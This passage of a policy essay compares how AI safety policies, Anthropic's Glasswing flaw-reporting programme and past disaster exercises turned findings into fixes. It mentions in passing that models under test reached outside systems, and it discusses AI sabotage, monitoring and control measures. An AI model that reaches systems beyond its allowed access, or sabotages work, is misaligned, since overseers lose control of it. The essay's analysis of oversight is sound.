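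Under the original policy's if-then commitments, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model's abilities passed a set threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This resembles the trigger that Clarke and Dercon proposed for floods, except that the agreed response was to delay training or deployment until those measures were in place.

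Anthropic's safety policy has worked at least once. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers for this purpose.

The trigger was much harder to measure than a river's level. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist. In these cases Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. That was the right response to unclear evidence, though it becomes expensive if the next safeguard costs far more than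 a classifier.

In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month limit. The company had set that limit itself and was free to change it after missing it, and its new policy allowed six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that rushing made the tests worse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do.

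| If a model could… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, at a standard that holds against well-resourced teams |
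| Plausibly commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting | Describe its abilities, tendencies and monitoring in published Risk Reports | A strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the model itself |

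If a model is capable of sabotage, Anthropic commits only to writing a report. It also expects to follow its own recommendation to the industry for such models, but does not guarantee this.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model's development or release may go ahead. The officer must also ensure that the work has enough resources, but the policy doesn't set a budget. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text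 by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, most with modest changes.

### The February 2026 change

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, ended the commitment to hold back regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

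Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It also said that its thresholds had been too ambiguous to persuade governments or rivals to act, that the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, for example, had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the stricter levels loosely enough to pass them, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

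In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes agreements between companies, or with governments, harder to reach. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the commitment in practice. In a second post with the same title, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time.

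The person who led the rewrite defends it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post argues that readers wrongly believed Anthropic was committing to pause unilaterally, and that some old requirements had distorted its safety work. GovAI narrowly sides with the company, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice.

That preference is reasonable, but it implies that the old policy was never a pre-committed plan. The board that adopted the rule could repeal it, and no customer or regulator had a contract preventing repeal. Anthropic also changed the rule before it had required much sacrifice. The company noted that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen.

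Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but only those that pass the research-automation threshold in the last row of the table. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. In a close race against a careless rival, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most, it says only that it would strongly consider delaying.

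Nine months later Anthropic did delay a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. None of the four thresholds in the July policy is specifically about hacking, so this looks like a decision made at the time. Supporters of the rewrite can fairly cite it as evidence that a company without a binding rule may still stop. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy, and a hospital or ministry can't base its own plans on what another organisation might decide at the time.

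### More findings than fixes

The fullest public count of findings and fixes from an AI company concerns flaws in other people's software. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Microsoft, Apple, the Linux Foundation and others access so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the people who maintain each project. In this programme the AI model serves as the red team, and people outside the company are responsible for the repairs.

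*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 of these flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date (2026) shows a better result.

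| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | The firms confirmed 6,009 as real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 sent directly |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix, with or without replying |

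The ledger marks 217 of the 629 as fixed, according to the German trade site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). The trend depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November. But Garrity's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), noted 421 patched flaws on the dashboard, which makes the increase 208. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral source.

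Many of the 4,866 reports are too recent to count as neglected flaws. The equivalent figure in September was 2,096, so more than half were added to the ledger within two months, and maintainers usually have about 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some of the reports are also wrong. Infosecurity Magazine calls the ledger's entries validated once duplicates and withdrawals are removed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports without an outside check, often because maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

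Severity ratings differ just as widely. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers know how people use their software, but they also have to do the repairs, so both sides have a reason to skew their ratings. In a queue this long, an inflated rating does harm because it delays work on a more serious flaw.

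Neither count includes repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. A patch also protects no one until users install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation.

By Anthropic's own figures, it is still reporting flaws faster than maintainers patch them. As of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a notice quoted by Openwall (2026). The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

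Anthropic engaged six security firms to check its findings but still says human review limits the pace. It has not had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. It has also worked with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through the reports they receive, but most of the effort goes into finding and checking flaws. Unlike the owner of a corrective action in FEMA's cycle, a maintainer gets the task by email, and the only deadline is the day the details become public. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of them.

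### What government red teams publish

Red teams tested ordinary networks long before anyone tested a language model, but there is little public record of what happened after those tests. In August 2026 CISA described tests of two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. At one, the red team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first intrusion. CISA had to start again from a position inside the network, and the staff intercepted some of that activity too.

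Bennet (2026) writes in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that CISA gave each organisation a detailed report and encouraged everyone else to act on the lessons. One lesson was to remove the internal divisions and administrative friction that slow a response. Bennet does not say how many weaknesses were fixed or give a date for a second test. Retesting the first organisation would be far more informative than issuing another advisory.

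*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, notes that even when a fix exists, problems of distribution, integration, staffing and cost can delay or prevent its use. The leaders ranked specifications for red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and incident playbooks third, but neither was among the ten priorities they considered most important. This suggests that both appeal partly because they are cheap. The report discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming.

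### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies publicly promised to fix the problems their checks find. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. They signed it then partly because models being tested had reached outside systems in a series of incidents.

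*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets controls to monitor its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator tests the controls again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and must also ensure that the company fixes the problems.

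The Accord's auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls work. This is a useful step beyond Anthropic's policy, under which an outside reviewer checks roughly once a year only whether the company followed its own procedures. The board committee also helps, because its members can ask an executive why a serious finding is still open after six months. But the Accord, as Mascellino describes it, has no time limit for repairs and no common scale of severity, so a company could leave a finding open for a long time and still say it was working on it.

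The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Mascellino. Until they set these standards, the auditors will have no common standard for judging a company's controls, so clean reports on different companies will be hard to compare.

The Accord has no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) points out that the signatories leave legislation for later, and that President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023. It also identifies a possible antitrust problem in the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared deadline for repairs might attract the same complaint unless a government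 set it.

Several states require companies to publish safety plans or report critical incidents, Illinois requires safety audits, and California is creating a process to validate AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for federal legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. This is consistent with what his company, Anthropic, argued in February, since a law that binds every developer would remove the main reason it gave for not binding itself.

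## Disaster exercises that foresaw a catastrophe and left no finished plan

The findings of disaster exercises are easier to trace than those of an AI company's red team, because after a catastrophe legislators and public inquiries can demand the minutes, emails and contracts and work out where a plan stalled. Detailed official records exist for an American hurricane exercise in 2004, a British influenza exercise in 2016 and an American influenza exercise in 2019. In each case, officials rehearsed an emergency much like the one that followed and predicted in writing much of what went wrong.

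### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that keep floodwater out but would also trap any that got in. After Hurricane Georges nearly hit the city in September 1998, Louisiana's emergency planners began to work out what would have happened if it had. In August 2000 the state asked FEMA to pay for a proper plan, and FEMA did not respond. *Hurricane Pam* (2006), a chapter of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, reconstructs the next five years.

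A new FEMA director visited the city in 2001, was surprised to find no federal plan for it, and began pursuing one. That October FEMA paid a contractor $97,000 to study the problem. The project then stopped and started for a year because of budget trouble, a dispute with the state over its scope, and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security. Officials had plenty of warnings in the meantime. In May 2002 FEMA's regional office estimated that about 100,000 residents had no transport, and in November 2003 a White House deputy national security adviser flew in for a detailed briefing.

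Money finally came in March 2004, and the planners had to spend it by 30 September. Planners normally write a plan before testing it in an exercise, but these had about six weeks, so they used the exercise to write the plan. FEMA thought their list of 14 topics was too expensive. The state cut six, including evacuation before the storm, which witnesses said other studies and plans already covered. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, blamed the cuts more on a lack of money. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), she said the cutbacks had also led the planners to simulate a less severe storm.

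The contractor for the exercise, Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the aim was to produce a "bridging document" between local and state plans and the national one. IEM held the first workshop 53 days after winning the contract. Over eight days in July 2004, more than 300 people worked through an imaginary Hurricane Pam, a slow-moving Category 3 storm that floods the city. In the scenario, 67,000 people would die, another 200,000 to 300,000 would need evacuating after landfall, and hospital generators would fail before anyone could move the patients. Two weeks after the exercise, IEM delivered a 120-page draft plan.

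The planners had always expected to need more workshops. They had to postpone one in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, about 1% of what it had committed to the exercise by the following summer. FEMA officials blamed "DHS taxes", their name for the money that the new Department of Homeland Security took from their budget. The committee reasonably thinks Louisiana should have considered paying the $15,000 itself.

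The next workshop, on transport, took place in late July 2005. It was meant to cover moving supplies, but the participants spent it on the buses that would carry rescued people to shelters, and judged themselves "less than 10% done" with that part of the plan. Their timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA transport supervisor thought the job needed 5,000 buses a day. The city's emergency chief said he had reserved local buses but lacked drivers qualified for an evacuation, and that the city was still negotiating with other transport companies.

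No level of government later arranged the buses. IEM hurriedly delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August 2005, two days before Katrina came ashore. More than 1,500 people died, according to the executive summary of the committee's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*.

### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held Crimson Contagion, a four-day functional exercise in which staff worked from more than 35 operations centres. It followed two tabletops and a seminar earlier that year. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists carry a new strain of bird flu home from China, and it reaches the United States through Chicago. The exercise began at the point in the scenario 47 days after the first American case. By then, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action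 Report* (2020), forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

Federal plans made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, but HHS could not assign tasks to other departments or pay for the work. FEMA does both after a hurricane, using its Disaster Relief Fund. A president opens that fund by declaring an emergency or a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law. The act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, and the exercise's players were unsure whether the act applied. A 1932 law let HHS request help from other departments if it reimbursed them, but HHS did not have enough money and would have had to ask Congress for more in the middle of the outbreak.

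HHS put the immediate need at more than $10 billion for vaccine manufacturing and other medical supplies. American factories could not make enough vaccines, masks, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and every other country would be trying to buy the same goods, so a delay in funding would let them buy first. A smaller problem was that HHS and FEMA sent the White House separate briefings, and nobody was sure which was official. States also did not know which channel to use to request supplies.

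The findings are unusually frank for a government report, but the report has no improvement plan, and its only appendix is a list of participants. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise, asked readers to work through the findings together and write the solutions into policies and procedures. HHS limited the report to people with a need to know. The public first heard of it during the pandemic, when the New York Times described an October 2019 draft in a story that Pulse Uganda reprinted as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. HHS released the final version in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

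HHS is not to blame for everything that remained undone. COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, five months after the exercise, and nobody can build a mask industry that quickly. But government lawyers could presumably have settled in the autumn of 2019 whether the Stafford Act applied, since President Trump used it for COVID-19 in March 2020.

The exercise also repeated earlier findings. HHS wrote that it "confirmed" gaps in authority and funding, and players earlier in the series had been just as confused about the Stafford Act. In its majority report on COVID-19, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) noted that federal officials had spent decades writing plans and identifying shortfalls, including after swine flu, Ebola and Zika. The committee listed years of insufficient funding among the remaining weaknesses.

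### Exercise Cygnus, and Alice before it

In October 2016, more than three years before the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise involving more than 950 people. It centred on four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) tracks the findings almost meeting by meeting.

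Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. One concerned hospitals' plan to free up beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a great deal of support to take them. The main conclusion was that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Ministers reacted quickly. In February 2017 Theresa May, the prime minister, told a subcommittee of the National Security Council that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced, but nobody there mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion. The following month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. Its work plan covered care homes, staff absence and a draft law, but left out three matters that ministers had raised, including whether to keep non-essential workers at home.

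The board had chairs, a list of tasks and a deadline of early 2018, which was much more formal structure than anything that followed Pam. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the head of the government's civil contingencies secretariat, warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources to the work. In April 2018 ministers said the work would take another year. Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, then took much of the staff. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial subcommittee above it never met after February 2017.

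In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. Scotland had done better, with eight incomplete when COVID-19 struck. Wales delayed its work because officials thought the UK government should first update the 2011 national influenza strategy, which was overdue for revision.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. The dates support this, since Hammond's warning came more than a year before the no-deal work peaked. Former ministers may well be right that Yellowhammer also helped. They told the Inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra people whom it could redeploy, and had built up stocks of critical medicines.

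Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, was much smaller but closer to the Covid-19 pandemic in that it simulated an outbreak of a coronavirus disease, MERS. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 contacts. The players discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak, and agreed 12 actions. These included a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a cost-benefit comparison of quarantine and self-isolation.

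The Department of Health was responsible for giving each action an owner but never did. Some actions were partly completed anyway, but nobody finished the briefing paper or the quarantine plan. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports that the Inquiry has since found that scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but for several months the country had no system for widespread testing, tracing or isolation.

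### Where the work stopped

| Exercise | Time before the disaster | What officials had finished | Where the work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 13 months | Draft plans for rescue, shelter and medical care | First at $15,000 for travel, then at buses and drivers |
| Crimson Contagion | 5 months | An after-action report | At the lead agency's lack of authority and money |
| Exercise Cygnus | 3 years and 3 months | 8 of 22 lessons by June 2020, and a draft law | At staff for the work, after which ministers stopped checking |
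| Exercise Alice | Almost 4 years | Parts of some actions | At the first step, because no action had an owner |

Money or staff ran short in three of the four cases, but on very different scales. Louisiana's planners needed money for some hotel rooms and petrol, which an official with a small discretionary budget could have provided in an afternoon. Britain's readiness board needed civil servants' time. HHS needed more than $10 billion, which only Congress could have provided.

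Cygnus suggests that assigning a task is not the main difficulty in getting it done. Its findings reached the prime minister and then a board with a work plan and a deadline, but most were still not implemented. Alice's actions seem closer to the capabilities that RAND's players requested for an AI emergency, which were specific enough to assign but had no owner. An inquiry can identify the obstacle that stopped a plan more easily than those the plan would have met next. If the Department of Health had found owners for Alice's 12 actions in 2016, they might have run into the staff shortage that later held up the readiness board.

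### The hindsight objection

These exercises are famous because a disaster followed. Governments also rehearse many emergencies that never happen, and nobody holds an inquiry into the plans those exercises left unfinished. Looking only at exercises that preceded a catastrophe therefore makes accurate predictions seem common and reveals little about how often neglected findings do harm. Studies that compare many exercises are better suited to that question.

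This selection of cases also leaves out successes. Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, is better remembered for the American vaccine stockpile that followed it. In a less familiar British example, an exercise in March 2015 tested whether four hospital centres in England could treat several Ebola patients at once. Each centre was confident about treating one patient but much less confident about several. Shortly afterwards, the health service created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which opened four treatment centres with two beds each. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry counts the programme as a notable success for small outbreaks. Eight beds are much easier to fund than the capacity to test a whole population, so the programme may have succeeded as much because the task was small as because of the people who carried it out.

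The exercises got a lot wrong but correctly identified which parts of the response would fail, so the objection that they were just lucky predictions is weaker. Pam's death toll was roughly 40 times Katrina's. Crimson Contagion and Cygnus were both about influenza, and Cygnus started too late in its imaginary pandemic for players to practise stopping the virus. In Britain, identifying the weak parts of the response was hardly luck. The Inquiry's timeline shows 13 main exercises between 2003 and 2018, five of them about SARS or MERS, and the same problems with testing, isolation, borders and hospital capacity kept coming back.

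Judging follow-through doesn't require a pandemic either. In 2018, before COVID-19 appeared, an auditor could have found that nobody had been assigned the actions from Exercise Alice, and that the readiness board was behind schedule and short of staff.

Hindsight distorts how we judge priorities. Since 2009 at least 32 emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to move staff between jobs. At the start of 2019 Britain had a date for leaving the EU, while nobody knew when the next pandemic would come. If medicines had run short that spring, an inquiry might have criticised officials for continuing to plan for influenza. This is a fair defence of the individuals, but it doesn't justify a system in which the same small team prepares for the next emergency and responds to the current one, because there will always be a current emergency to take people away from preparation.

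### What the unfinished plans were worth

The draft Pam plan did some good. Search-and-rescue crews in New Orleans used its "lily-pad" method, dropping people on the nearest high ground and going back for more while others took the survivors to a medical station. They rescued thousands of people this way, and two of the three medical stations planned at the workshops received some of them. FEMA's senior official in Louisiana placed IEM staff in the operations centres to remind everyone what they had agreed. The night before landfall, a FEMA manager read the draft and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had started.

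Much of the praise for Pam comes from IEM's president and officials then under heavy criticism. But the senators, who had no reason to flatter them, wrote in *Hurricane Katrina* that officials had used the draft's ideas with some success in critical parts of the response.

The evacuation before landfall does not belong on this list, because the planners had cut pre-storm evacuation from the exercise and, as a FEMA official told the committee, Louisiana already had its own evacuation plan, with routes and maps. Police opened inbound motorway lanes to outbound traffic (contraflow), and most residents with cars got away. That probably saved more lives than anything in the draft plan.

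The lily-pad method also failed in part. Crews left many people on dry ground with no food, water or onward transport, some of them for days. An idea on paper was enough to improve the rescues because the boats, helicopters and trained crews already existed. Moving people onward required the buses and drivers that the July workshop had asked for and nobody had hired. This suggests, as a rough rule, that a partial plan can help people make better use of existing resources but can't make up for missing ones.

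Cygnus fits the rule fairly well. The readiness board finished its draft law and some of its work on handling excess deaths, and much of that work was writing. It did not finish planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. A draft law is useful because a parliament can pass a ready text within days. The benefits of Crimson Contagion are less clear. HHS and FEMA staff got to know each other's operations, and officials confirmed that they could hold crisis meetings by video, which they were all doing within months. Nobody has measured the value of either.

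### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke (not the Daniel Clarke of *Dull Disasters?*) offers a harsher explanation of why plans fail. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident, clean up huge oil spills and survive a nuclear war. Nobody had experience of such events, so the planners scaled up from smaller ones they understood. Clarke argued that the plans had little chance of working but still served a purpose by persuading the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that experts had the danger under control.

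Parts of Britain's preparation match this description. Public Health England, the agency responsible for detecting outbreaks, had a system for tracing the contacts of a few Ebola patients, and it used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. In January 2017 it told scientific advisers it was confident that it had done everything possible about the limits on laboratory capacity. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the readiness board had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". Hammond had warned a year before Hancock took office that the work lacked resources. The Inquiry concluded that reports had become an end in themselves, and that officials used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished tasks.

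The documents from Pam and Crimson Contagion admitted their gaps, so they do not count as fantasy documents. Louisiana's planners said they had done less than a tenth of the work on buses, and HHS said the money would not be enough. Neither document could have reassured its readers. An honest draft with gaps is a less serious problem than a fantasy document because readers can see what is missing and ask for it.

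A weakness of Clarke's label is that it is easiest to apply after a plan has failed. Every plan for an unprecedented event extrapolates from something, and some of these plans work. A fairer test, which anyone can apply beforehand, is whether the plan relies on something that nobody has arranged. New Orleans assumed it would have drivers for its buses, and British hospitals assumed that care homes could take their patients. Governments planning for a rogue AI system may be similarly tempted to extrapolate from an ordinary cyberattack, the obvious smaller event, because none has managed a large emergency involving such a system.

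### Exercise Pegasus

Britain has since held Exercise Pegasus, which ministers billed as the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history, with every government department taking part (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The main exercise days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, and covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease.

The design addresses several criticisms of Cygnus. The disease was a novel enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so the players could not fall back on influenza plans. They also had to try to contain it, which players in Cygnus never did. In *Pandemic Preparedness*, a ministerial statement to the House of Lords, Merron (2025) also committed the government to publishing the findings. By contrast, the association representing English councils had obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through another organisation's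 lawsuit, and first heard of Alice in 2022.

On 25 March 2026 the government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy, a task left over from Cygnus. It also put about £1 billion into health protection, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. The UK Health Security Agency is to build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and the government will add to its stocks of protective and testing equipment.

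This is far more than followed Cygnus or Alice, though it is hard to say how much of it Pegasus caused. The government says that early findings from the exercise informed the strategy, but so did COVID-19, which had already clearly shown the need for testing capacity. Several of the measures are also still promises. Officials will review departments' response plans and draft an All Pandemic Hazards Bill for ministers to introduce if they need it. A draft bill was also one of the few things the readiness board finished.

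The full findings are due in winter 2026, according to the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The Inquiry had recommended a faster and more specific response, in which governments would publish an action plan within six months of the end of an exercise, stating each step and which body would take it (Scottish Government, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). If officials had done this after Alice, everyone could have seen by the end of 2016 that no body had been assigned to the steps.

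Whether Pegasus has missed that deadline depends on when the exercise ended. If it ended on the last main exercise day, the six months ran out on 30 April 2026. But a minister told the Lords in January that the government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the six months run from then, the action plan is due around the turn of the year. That is a reasonable reading of the rule, but it lets a government postpone its action plan by adding another phase to the exercise.

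## How response money is set aside before an event

A published action plan that names who is responsible for each step still needs money. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, HHS found that it would have to ask Congress for more than $10 billion during a pandemic. Pre-arranged finance is meant to avoid such requests. A government, donor or insurer approves the money in advance and releases it once agreed conditions are met.

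*Falling short?*, Development Initiatives' review of humanitarian funding, separates "fuel" money, which pays for the response when a plan starts, from "build" money, which pays for setting the plan up. AI exercises usually show a need for both. In the invented county, the $201,600 reserve for extra call-takers is fuel money, but the county also needs build money to train them and run the night drill. A finance office can easily approve one kind of funding and forget the other.

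### From a finding to money that someone can spend

Before an agency can request money to act on a finding, someone has to estimate the cost. In the US federal government, the agency then includes the item in its budget proposal, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides whether to keep it in the president's request. Congress has to pass an appropriation, the law that lets the agency spend the money. OMB then releases the money, sometimes with conditions. An item can be dropped at any of these stages even if no one has decided that the finding was wrong.

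CISA held its first AI tabletop in June 2024, about three months before federal agencies normally send their budget proposals to OMB. A costed finding could just have made the budget round for the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025. But Congress was deadlocked over immigration enforcement, and CISA's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), had a record shutdown from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Temporary funding laws generally don't let agencies start new work, so even a finding submitted on time might have waited 22 months for its money.

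A finding that surfaced only with the playbook, in January 2025, would have fallen into the next budget round. The White House (2026) published the request for that round in April 2026, and the resulting House bill, the *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), left committee on 12 June. Shutdowns also interrupt the exercises. Gottumukkala (2026), testifying for CISA three days before this shutdown began, warned that it would strain cyber response, training and exercises.

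Ordinary budgets are also a bad place to keep money for emergencies, because most of it expires at the end of the year. If no emergency comes by then, the agency loses what it held back. For 2027, the White House requested $2.5 billion for the DHS secretary's office, of which only $145 million would remain available until September 2028.

An agency can shorten the wait by holding its exercises in spring, so costed findings are ready for the autumn budget round. It can also choose remedies that existing budgets and purchasing powers cover, as the Army did. This works for a pilot of a software tool, but not for anything on the scale of HHS's $10 billion.

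### What voters reward

The budget calendar explains why money comes late, but not why preparedness gets so little of it. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on natural disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) trace much of this gap to elections.

One study matched federal spending and disaster damage in American counties with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time, so that counties that always vote the same way would not distort the result, and it adjusted for nationwide swings. When relief in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Voters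 rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 over time. The $15 is an average across projects that the government chose to fund, which were probably the most urgent, so an additional dollar would prevent less damage. When they analyzed spending meant to improve the response separately, such as training for first responders, they found no clear effect on damage. The benefit came from other preparedness work, a category that includes flood control. An AI response plan resembles the training more than the flood control, so the $15 estimate is a poor argument for funding one. However, Healy and Malhotra counted only damage to property and crops,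 and a well-trained response may mainly save lives.

The voting result also has limits. Governments do not hand out relief at random, and counties that had supported the president's party received more. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but no such control is perfect. They also had no measure of news coverage, so they could not tell whether voters disliked preparedness spending or had never heard about it.

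In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short think lack of information is the likelier explanation. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would prioritise preventing disasters and 20% would prioritise relief. Even among Trump voters and people who distrust government, strong majorities chose prevention. Survey answers don't commit anyone to spending money, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

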